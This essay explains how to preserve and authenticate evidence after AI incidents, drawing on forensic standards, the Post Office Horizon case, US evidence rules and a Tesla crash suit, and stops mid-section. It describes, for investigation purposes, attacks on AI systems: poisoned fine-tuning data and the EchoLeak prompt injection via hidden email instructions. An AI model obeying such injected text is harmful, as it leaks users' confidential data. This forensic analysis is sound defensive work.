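# Chain of Custody for Evidence in AI Incident Investigations

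## What chain of custody is and what it must cover in an AI incident

Chain of custody is the documented history of who collected, held, copied, moved or changed a piece of evidence, and when. Police keep one for a knife or a blood sample, and forensic examiners keep one for a seized hard drive. Investigators also need one after an AI system causes harm. They have to establish what instructions the system received, which model was running and what it produced, and the records that show this often belong to the companies under suspicion.

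*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident that shows how much evidence there is to preserve. A regulated financial advisory firm gives its clients an assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the client's message, usually hidden from the client) and a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents from which the software adds passages to the model's input). It also has each client's history and a tool that can execute transactions after certain policy checks have run. Over some weeks, its advice increasingly favours a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

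At least five causes are plausible, and they all look the same to a client. Someone may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, or corrupted an entry in the retrieval store. An attacker may have used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. The provider may have updated the model, or the controls on the transaction tool may have been weak.

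But these causes leave traces in different places. To prove that an entry was corrupted, an investigator needs a copy of the store from when the assistant gave the advice. Prompt injection shows up only in the full text that the model received. Proving a poisoned fine-tune requires the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The investigator needs a dated record of versions to identify an update, and the logs of the policy checks to identify weak tool controls. A firm that kept only its chat transcripts could show that clients got bad advice but could show almost nothing about why.

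### From a seized laptop to a hash

The handling rules developed around physical objects. Suppose police seize a laptop from an office. Under the procedure in *Handling of digital evidence*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the investigator photographs the scene and writes down the laptop's make, model, serial number and whether it is on. The investigator then labels the laptop and its cables, packs them and takes them to a laboratory, where staff inventory everything and lock it in a room away from heat, damp and dust. The custody record lists each person who handled the laptop and the time, date and purpose of every transfer. If the laptop left the office on Monday and reached the laboratory on Thursday, and the record doesn't show who had it in between, the defence can argue that anyone could have altered it during those three days.

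The files inside need more protection, because a person can change them without leaving a mark on the casing, and even opening a file can alter its recorded access time. The examiner therefore copies the drive before opening any files. The drive is connected through a write blocker, which stops the computer from writing to it, and the examiner makes an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted files and unused space. The original then goes back into storage. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) recommends making a master copy as well as a working copy, so that an analyst who damages the working copy can make another without touching the original.

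To show that the copy is exact, the examiner compares its hash with the original's. A hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function derives from a file. Under SHA-256, a widely used function, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e. Capitalizing the "h" gives a string that begins 185f8db32271fe25 and bears no resemblance to the first. Anyone with the same file and the same function gets the same string, so the other side's expert can repeat the check years later.

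Some older hash functions are no longer reliable. UNODC's *Standards and best practices for digital forensics* warns of weaknesses and cites work on MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have produced collisions for both, meaning two different files with the same hash. Even with a sound function, a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone first computed its hash. Anyone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat this check, so the hash should be signed, timestamped and stored separately from the file. Tamper-evident logs, which link each entry's hash to the previous one, make such a swap easier to detect.

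### The standards and their limits

The main international standard is ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually cited as ISO/IEC 27037. Identification means searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it. Collection means gathering the physical items that contain it, while acquisition means copying the data. Preservation means keeping the evidence in its original condition. The whole process must be auditable, justifiable, repeatable and reproducible. A process is repeatable if it gives the same results in the same environment, and reproducible if it gives them on a different computer with a different operator. The standard's definition of spoliation covers both making a harmful change to evidence and allowing one through neglect.

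ISO/IEC 27037 stops before anyone interprets the evidence. The guide by Kent and colleagues, published by the US standards agency NIST as Special Publication 800-86, covers the whole path through collection, examination, analysis and reporting. They wrote it for organisations handling their own security incidents, and they warn readers not to treat it as legal advice or as a manual for criminal investigations. Their custody rules are concrete:

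- keep a log of every person who had the evidence, what they did to it and when;
- store it securely when nobody is using it;
- analyse only copies, and verify both original and copy;
- where possible, make one person the evidence custodian, with sole responsibility for labelling and recording each item.

When it is unclear whether anyone will need the evidence, their default is to preserve it.

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) gives system administrators similar advice and adds a rule about what to collect first.

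All three documents date from 2012 or earlier. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27037*, a reference page updated in August 2026, lists the 2012 first edition as current and confirmed without change in 2018. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016* (2012), the British edition of the same text, has the status "Current, Under Review". NIST (2006) updated its web notice for SP 800-86 in February 2025, but the guide is still the 2006 version. The document history of RFC 3227 shows no revision since 2002.

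ISO/IEC 27037's scope is a bigger limitation here than its age. The standard deals with drives, phones, cameras and networked computers, and UNODC notes that it was not designed for cloud computing. Most commercial AI models run in the cloud. Investigators cannot physically seize the financial assistant, so collection in the standard's sense is impossible and only acquisition remains, typically as an export that the provider's or the firm's own staff make from a live database. Kent and colleagues advise against taking a bit-for-bit image of a whole device while it is in use, because its files and memory keep changing and nobody can validate the copy. The first hash therefore dates from the export, and the investigator depends on the company's own controls for everything earlier.

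Models that people run on their own computers are an exception. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) covers Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running such models. The investigator can image the computer as they would any laptop, and has to document custody from the imaging to the last step of the analysis.

### Four tests for a record

A record of an AI incident has to pass four tests before it can carry much weight.

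- Authenticity: the record is what its holder says it is. If the firm produces a log as the conversation between a named client and the assistant, it must be able to tie the log to that client, that session and that model.
- Integrity: the record has not changed since its capture. Hashes and custody forms serve this test.
- Completeness: nothing relevant is missing. A genuine, unaltered transcript fails if it leaves out the documents that the software retrieved for the model.
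- Accuracy at capture: the record matched what really happened at the moment the system wrote it.

The older guidance is weakest on whether records were accurate when first made. Brezinski and Killalea ask that computer evidence be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. By "reliable" they mean that nothing in how the evidence was collected or later handled casts doubt on it. This definition doesn't cover whether a log was accurate before anyone collected it.

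Careful handling cannot correct a log entry that was false when it was written. For example, the assistant's software might write "policy check passed" just before it runs the check, and the check might then crash. Even if the file were hashed a second later and every custodian signed for it, the flawless custody record would only show that the false entry had been preserved.

Less dramatic versions of this are probably common. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026), an audit of a test for models that read medical images, sets out which evidence is too weak to identify what ran. A label such as the name of an experimental condition does not establish which prompt went to the model, so the auditor needs the text of the request itself. A model's family name, or an alias that the provider can point at a new version, does not establish which model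 answered. The auditor needs the exact identifier that the provider resolved the alias to, with the time and the address of the service. An "ok" in a log does not show that a usable output arrived. Where the stronger evidence is missing, the audit's rule is to restrict the claim, and the same rule would suit an incident report. Brezinski and Killalea also tell collectors to record how far the system's clock has drifted, since an error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of two events.

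### What an AI incident leaves behind

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the useful information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. The table combines their list with the inventory in Dehghantanha and Homayoun. It assumes, as in the example, that one company (the deployer) uses a model that another (the provider) develops and runs.

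| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How fast it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Deployer; provider if it logs requests; sometimes the user | When the log expires, or at once if nobody logs it |
| System prompt | Deployer, for its own instructions | At the next edit, unless the deployer keeps old versions |
| Assembled context window (the full text the model received for one response) | Whoever runs the software that assembles or receives it | Usually with the request, unless that software saves it |
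| Sampling settings (such as temperature and random seed, which govern chance in the choice of words) | Deployer for the settings it chooses; provider for the rest | With the request, unless logged |
| Model version and weights | Provider; the deployer may see only a version name | Weights are stable while the provider keeps them, but the version in service can change without notice |
| Retrieval store | Deployer | Whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document |
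| Tool calls (commands the agent sends to other software) and their results | Deployer and the tool's operator | Instantly in transit; saved traces last as long as the logs |
| Outputs | User, deployer, often the provider | When the log expires |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Provider, or whoever did the fine-tuning | Slowly |

The context window is easy to overlook. A firm can keep the client's message, the system prompt and the whole retrieval store and still not know what reached the model, because the software assembles a new text for each request. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described the attack but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, omitted what an investigator would need to explain it, including the email as it entered the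 model's input, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized the difference and complied anyway. Even the written reasoning might not settle this, because it does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

Tool calls leave records with more than one party, so investigators may be able to check one against another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's log is better for seeing how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool operator's log shows more about what the tool itself did. Investigators also need to know whose credentials each call carried. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes this point for security incidents, because the identity behind a call helps to show whether someone managed permissions badly or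 bypassed the access controls. For the unauthorised transaction, it matters a great deal whether the assistant used the client's login or an account belonging to the firm.

Routine deletion can also destroy evidence. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The assistant in the example misbehaved for several weeks before the transaction, so a 30-day log could have lost the first bad conversations by the time anyone complained. Full logs are expensive and contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such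 as help with financial decisions.

### What to collect first

Investigators collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. RFC 3227 gives an example order for an ordinary computer, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-step version for AI systems. The table shows the two orders side by side, but items in the same row share only their rank.

| Rank | Ordinary computer (RFC 3227) | AI system (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) |
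|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor registers and cache | Memory of the AI chips, including the model's intermediate calculations |
| 2 | Main memory, process table, network tables, kernel statistics | Assembled context window |
| 3 | Temporary file systems | Network traffic and tool calls in transit |
| 4 | Disk | Memory of the host computer and the agent software |
| 5 | Remote logs and monitoring data | Serving and inference logs |
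| 6 | Physical configuration and network layout | Retrieval store |
| 7 | Archival media | Saved agent and tool-call traces, agent memory |
| 8 | | Model checkpoints and weights |
| 9 | | Training data, pipeline and lineage |

The RFC's order mostly follows storage hardware, while the AI order follows the stages by which a model is created and answers a request. A responder who reaches a hacked computer while it is still running can often copy its memory. But by the time someone notices that an assistant has been giving bad advice, the top three layers for those conversations are gone unless a logging or capture system was already in place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery of the chips' memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. The upper part of their list is therefore more useful for deciding what a company should record in advance than for responding on the day of the incident.

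Investigators also need to check the ranking against the actual deletion dates. The retrieval store ranks below the logs, but if staff edit it every hour, investigators may need to take a snapshot of it before they preserve a log that won't be deleted for three weeks.

Trying to fix the problem can destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence. The advisory firm would make a similar mistake if it deleted the suspicious document, rewrote the system prompt or asked the provider for a newer model before taking the snapshots. These are sensible ways to protect clients, and the firm can do them without losing evidence if it takes the snapshots first.

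### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their whole procedure around three levels of investigator access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the training process, and is typical of a provider examining its own model. A company that deploys someone else's model usually has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts, the retrieval store and tool-call traces, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and timing, and has to ask for anything more. Real cases often don't fit these levels exactly, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without system prompts.

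Comparing these levels with the order of volatility shows that the evidence that disappears fastest survives only if somebody had arranged to record it. The most durable evidence, such as weights and training data, is often the best for explaining a cause, but it usually stays with the provider. The party harmed first is therefore often the least able to obtain the evidence that would explain the harm. In the example, the advisory firm at least has its own logs, but its clients have little beyond their own messages and account statements.

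The firm, with grey-box access, freezes the retrieval store and exports its traces with hashes and timestamps. It finds that the suspect retrieval entry does not reproduce the steering by itself, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this as medium confidence. The test of the retrieval entry relies on replay, which means running the same input again, and a model may answer differently the next time. The finding about the policy checks depends on the log having been accurate when it was captured.

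The provider preserves and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data. It then uses training-data attribution, a family of techniques that estimate which training examples contributed to a given behaviour, and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set. This finding is rated high confidence, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution elsewhere that such techniques are often approximate in large models, hard for outsiders to reproduce, and better treated as indicators than as proof. The provider is also investigating itself. Its finding is easier to believe here because it implicates the provider's own data. If the provider had cleared its data and blamed the firm's deployment, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked the claim without access to the same weights and data.

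The regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names others report to it, and it later learns that the provider has updated the model. It builds a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original's behaviour, and uses it to show that the harmful advice was systematic. It cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused the advice, so it has low confidence in its conclusion. It lacks model version attestation, which is verifiable, timestamped proof that a particular output came from a particular model version and configuration.

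The firm files an incident report that draws on the provider's work. It assigns high confidence to the poisoned fine-tune, medium confidence to the path through the deployment and, because the model has since changed, low confidence to the behaviour visible from outside. The low grade seems too harsh for the claim that the assistant gave the advice, since authentic and unaltered transcripts would establish that without a rerun. It suits the broader claim that the original model would behave this way again.

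These grades come from an invented case with a predetermined answer, so they illustrate the procedure but do not test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet tried it out across many real cases, and parts of it, above all preserving evidence with only black-box access, need tools that don't exist yet.

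## Computer records in court and the Post Office Horizon convictions

For more than a decade, British courts mishandled cases involving a computer system whose records could be false from the moment it wrote them. Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each sale and payment at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office usually investigated and prosecuted these cases itself.

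Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, including cases that other authorities brought. There had been only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999. The more than sixfold rise in the yearly rate should have made somebody suspect the new software. The public inquiry into the scandal, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of it.

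### What was wrong with the branch accounts

A group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued, and the High Court (2019) examined the software in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*. Experts for both sides agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that left lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 online replacement was only slightly better.

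One of the bugs is named after Dalmellington, the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015. A member of staff was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze, and they pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded another £8,000 with each press, so the record was wrong from the moment it was created. The accounts then showed a delivery of £32,000, which left the branch £24,000 short.

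Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and in the first version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could do this, but Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that it could, and the High Court agreed. Remote access doesn't prove that anyone altered a particular defendant's accounts. But a prosecutor who relied on those accounts needed to show who had access and what they had done with it, and sub-postmasters had no means of finding out.

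Fujitsu kept a fuller record, called the audit data, of the transactions that each branch's terminals had sent. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract allowed only a limited number each year without further charge, and investigators often relied on simpler reports. Even the extracts could mislead. In October 2012, the records of a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, showed the reversal of a £76.09 phone-bill payment. The Post Office's management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had made the reversal, but the sub-postmaster denied it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, explained that Horizon had made the reversal itself while recovering from a lost connection, which the standard extract did not make clear. Helen Rose, the Post Office analyst who looked into the case in 2013, worried that prosecutors were using the same kind of data in court.

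The criminal appeals show what happened when nobody checked the data behind Horizon's totals. Josephine Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, and pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007 after Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. By the time the Court of Appeal decided *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Post Office accepted that there was no sign that anyone had obtained the audit data in her case. It also had no proof of an actual loss, as opposed to a shortage that Horizon had calculated.

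The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it because the defendants could not have had a fair trial and because prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. In these cases the prosecution depended on Horizon being reliable, and the Post Office had neither properly investigated the system's reliability nor disclosed what it knew about the bugs. The other three appeals failed because the court found that the evidence against those defendants did not depend on Horizon in the same way. The judgment also describes an August 2013 warning from Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, who had heard that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of a call about problems with Horizon. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

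### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made all this harder to expose. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred computer records from criminal trials unless the party offering them could show that there was no reasonable ground for thinking improper use had made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that most errors came from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch, and that compliance was becoming difficult as systems grew more complicated. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current position to that Act.

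Without section 69, courts fell back on a presumption from the common law. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, they assume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The presumption is rebuttable, so if a defendant can point to a relevant fault, the prosecution must prove that the system worked. This is sensible for a parking meter or a kitchen scale. But a sub-postmaster needed Fujitsu's error records to show faults, and could not easily argue for disclosure of those records without already having some evidence of faults.

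It seems doubtful that section 69 would have prevented the convictions. Fujitsu's standard witness statements kept using the section's language about a computer operating properly long after the repeal, and in *Bates* a Fujitsu employee, Andrew Dunks, gave the same assurance. Dunks denied that the company had a standard form of words for these statements, but the High Court found that it plainly did. Staff who signed this wording when no law required it would presumably have signed it under section 69 too. The stronger argument for the old rule is that it gave the defence a named person to question about the system, and put the burden of explaining the system on the side that had access to it.

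Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice ran a 12-week call for evidence from 21 January 2025. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption "increasingly unfit", while the former lawyer Stephen Mason wanted a group of experts to write and update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, argued that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for AI that works by probabilities. There is good reason for this view, since a language model can write a false sentence while working as designed, so proof that the computer was "operating properly" is little evidence that the sentence is true.

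In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). No such requirement appears to have become law. The ministry still lists its call for evidence as closed, with no published outcome, and the government that launched it left office in 2026. The presumption therefore seems to be still in force in late 2026, more than five years after *Hamilton*. Meanwhile, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that a bug in the court service's own IT caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or seemingly lost, and that the bug was covered up.

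### Admitting a machine record under the American rules

The US Federal Rules of Evidence contain no general presumption of this kind, but they set a low standard for admitting a record. Under Rule 901(a), a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For a machine's output, a party can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

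Two rules that took effect in 2017 often make it unnecessary to call a witness for this purpose. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process generated the record and produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a process of digital identification has authenticated a copy of data, usually by showing that the copy's hash matches the original's. Under both rules, the other side must receive reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

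*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which studies federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the complaint that the rule's text, which uses the phrase "accurate result", conflates authentication with reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, treats them as separate requirements with different thresholds. In its view, a Rule 902(13) certificate settles authenticity, but the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. A Horizon printout with a certificate from Fujitsu would probably have passed the authenticity stage.

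A gap in custody rarely keeps evidence out, because the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably accept the item as genuine, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. The Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that such gaps normally affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the admission of seized marijuana even though one of the agents who handled it did not testify. The laptop that nobody could account for between Monday and Thursday would probably be admitted too, and the defence could raise the three-day gap before the jury. A judge can still exclude a record if the gap is so serious, or the signs of tampering so strong, that no reasonable jury could find it genuine.

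Letting the jury weigh a gap in the chain of custody, rather than excluding the evidence, keeps courts from losing a lot of good evidence to clerical mistakes such as a missing signature. But this protects the other side only if it can find the gap and explain why it matters. Without the error records or the audit data, sub-postmasters had little basis for arguing that the Horizon evidence deserved less weight.

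### Expert methods and lost records

An authentic log often needs an expert to interpret it, and the expert's methods have to pass Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. These conditions grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to examine the method as well as the expert's credentials. Under the *Daubert* test, judges ask:

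- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it;
- what its known or potential error rate is, and what standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

No single factor decides the matter, and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to technical experts who aren't scientists.

Much of the evidence about the causes of an AI incident would face this test. Suppose the provider in the invented case of the financial assistant calls an expert to trace the bad advice to poisoned training examples. The other side would ask how often the technique identifies the wrong examples in a model of that size. Since these techniques are often approximate, the expert might not have a good answer. Rerunning a prompt raises a similar problem. If the expert reran it ten times with the same version,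 settings and full input and got ten bad answers, that would be good evidence that the model tends to give bad advice, but much weaker evidence of what it wrote to one client in February.

If the records no longer exist, the issue is spoliation, meaning the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic information. It applies only if three conditions are met. First, the party had a duty to preserve the information because litigation was under way or reasonably foreseeable. Second, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. Third, the information cannot be restored or replaced through further discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. If a copy turns up elsewhere, as the crash data did in the dispute over Tesla's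 records, Rule 37(e) no longer applies.

When all these conditions are met, the remedy depends on harm and intent. If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice, such as allowing evidence about the loss. The judge can go further and instruct the jury that it may or must presume the missing information was unfavourable, dismiss the case, or enter default judgment. These severe penalties require a finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

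This leaves a wide gap for AI logs. In the advisory firm example, the logs might expire after 30 days. If the client complains on day 40, with nothing earlier to suggest a claim, the conversation is already gone and the firm has probably broken no duty under Rule 37(e). If the client complains on day 20 and nobody switches off the deletion, the conversation is still lost, but the client may get a cure for the prejudice. To get the presumption, the client would have to prove intent, which is difficult when the deletion was automatic.

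### What the output is supposed to prove

Lawyers can offer the same AI output for two different purposes. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an example of one, where a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. The officer is offering the output as proof of who committed the crime. Even a perfect record of the conversation would be of little use, because the output's value as proof depends on whether ChatGPT had a reliable way to identify the perpetrator.

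Suppose a client sues because an AI assistant recommended a fraudulent product. The client offers the output as evidence of what the assistant wrote, not as evidence that the recommendation was sound. The model's reliability therefore doesn't matter unless a party disputes how the model would normally behave. The court needs to know whether the log is genuine, unaltered and complete, and whether the logging software recorded the words correctly.

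Evidence law has long made this distinction for human speech. An out-of-court statement is hearsay when a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true, but not when the party only needs to prove that somebody said it. The rule does not fit AI output well, because the federal definition of hearsay covers statements by people. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin still looks to hearsay law for a solution.

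An investigator might use a single log entry to prove both that a system wrote something and that what it wrote is true. Suppose the financial assistant wrote to its client, "I made the trade after the policy check passed." The log may prove that the assistant wrote this, but not that the check passed or even ran. An investigator would need the checking software's records for that. In the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office treated a record as proof of the fact it described. It used printouts of what Horizon had calculated to prove that money was missing.

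### Proposed Rule 707

The rule that American judges proposed for AI evidence deals mostly with the first of these uses. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI, but it applies less clearly when someone offers the output without an expert, such as through a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. As published in August 2025, proposed Rule 707 would have applied the four Rule 702 requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence coming from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the drafting committee's example was an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something.

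Critics objected most to the breadth of the published text. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, if the text is read literally, a computer printout is machine-generated evidence. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried about the rule's effect on geolocation data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Other critics expected the cost of experts to favour richer litigants. Some thought the rule was too narrow because it would not help when a party denies having used AI.

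The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing proposed Rule 707. In a 13-page letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026), the department argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new one was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association countered that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In response to the fear that Rule 707 would encourage this, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that current rules already allow it. She seems to be right, at least where the witness isn't an expert. The department's position deserves some caution because federal prosecutors are among the most likely to offer such evidence.

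In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to move the rule forward and redrafted it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note lists what judges should consider, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Record-keeping would therefore affect whether a judge admits the AI's conclusion.

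But the redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover an accounting program like Horizon. It also wouldn't ordinarily cover a chatbot log that a party offers only to show what the chatbot wrote.

The Committee is keeping a second draft rule, Rule 901(c), in reserve for deepfakes. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first need evidence to support the allegation. The side offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The Committee does not think the change is necessary yet because it has seen too few disputes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with deepfake issues. The rule could cover an invented chatbot transcript made with generative AI, but the usual low standard would apply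 if someone had typed over a real transcript in a text editor.

Neither draft is law. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that Rule 707 would not take effect for more than three years. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to examine whether either rule is necessary. The prospects since then look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

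### A certificate for an exported chatbot log

For now, someone who wants to prove what a chatbot wrote will mostly use Rules 901 and 902. Suppose a client sues the advisory firm, and the firm's records manager exports the client's conversations with the assistant for February 2026. To get the export admitted without a live witness, the manager could sign a certificate under penalty of perjury that combines the certifications in Rules 902(13) and 902(14). The table shows what the certificate might contain.

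| What the records manager certifies | What this leaves unproved |
|---|---|
| I run the firm's conversation database and know how it works. | What happened inside the provider's systems, which the manager cannot see |
| The software automatically saves each message and reply with an account number and time, and regular tests show that it does so accurately. | Whether it worked correctly during these conversations, and whether the client or someone else using the account typed the messages |
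| On 3 March 2026 I exported every entry that the database held for this account for February. | Anything deleted before 3 March, and anything the database never stored, such as retrieved documents |
| The hash of the file given to the court matches the hash I computed when I made the export. | Whether anyone changed an entry between February and the export |
| The database labels the replies with the model name shown in the file. | Which version of the model produced them, if the provider can change the version behind that name |

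If the client only wants to show that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product, this certificate is probably enough to get the log before the jury. The firm could still dispute the log's accuracy, though it would be disputing its own records. The client's own messages may need separate treatment. If one reads "I told my adviser in January that I wanted no risk", the client cannot use the log alone to prove the January conversation, because that would be hearsay.

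The certificate is much less useful for explaining the advice, because it contains no system prompt and no full context window. The manager could close some of these gaps by also exporting and certifying the prompt history and the retrieval store, if the firm kept them. For the period before the export, the manager could add the database's access records, which would show which administrators had permission to change entries and whether any did. Normally only the provider can certify which version answered, so the client's lawyer would need a second certificate from the provider and would have to request it before the provider's logs expired.

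## The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The records manager in the last example could certify only what a database search found, and a search can miss a file that exists. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have the most detailed record of what its software had detected. But the file had reached Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash.

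On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the federal court in Miami combined the cases.

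### From the car to Tesla's servers

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally bundles the relevant data into a single TAR file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. The snapshot includes camera video, messages between the car's components, and data from the event data recorder, the basic crash recorder that vehicle regulations cover. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car then compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air, and Tesla's system unpacks it and spreads the files across its servers. Tesla can then use the files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software was detecting and planning.

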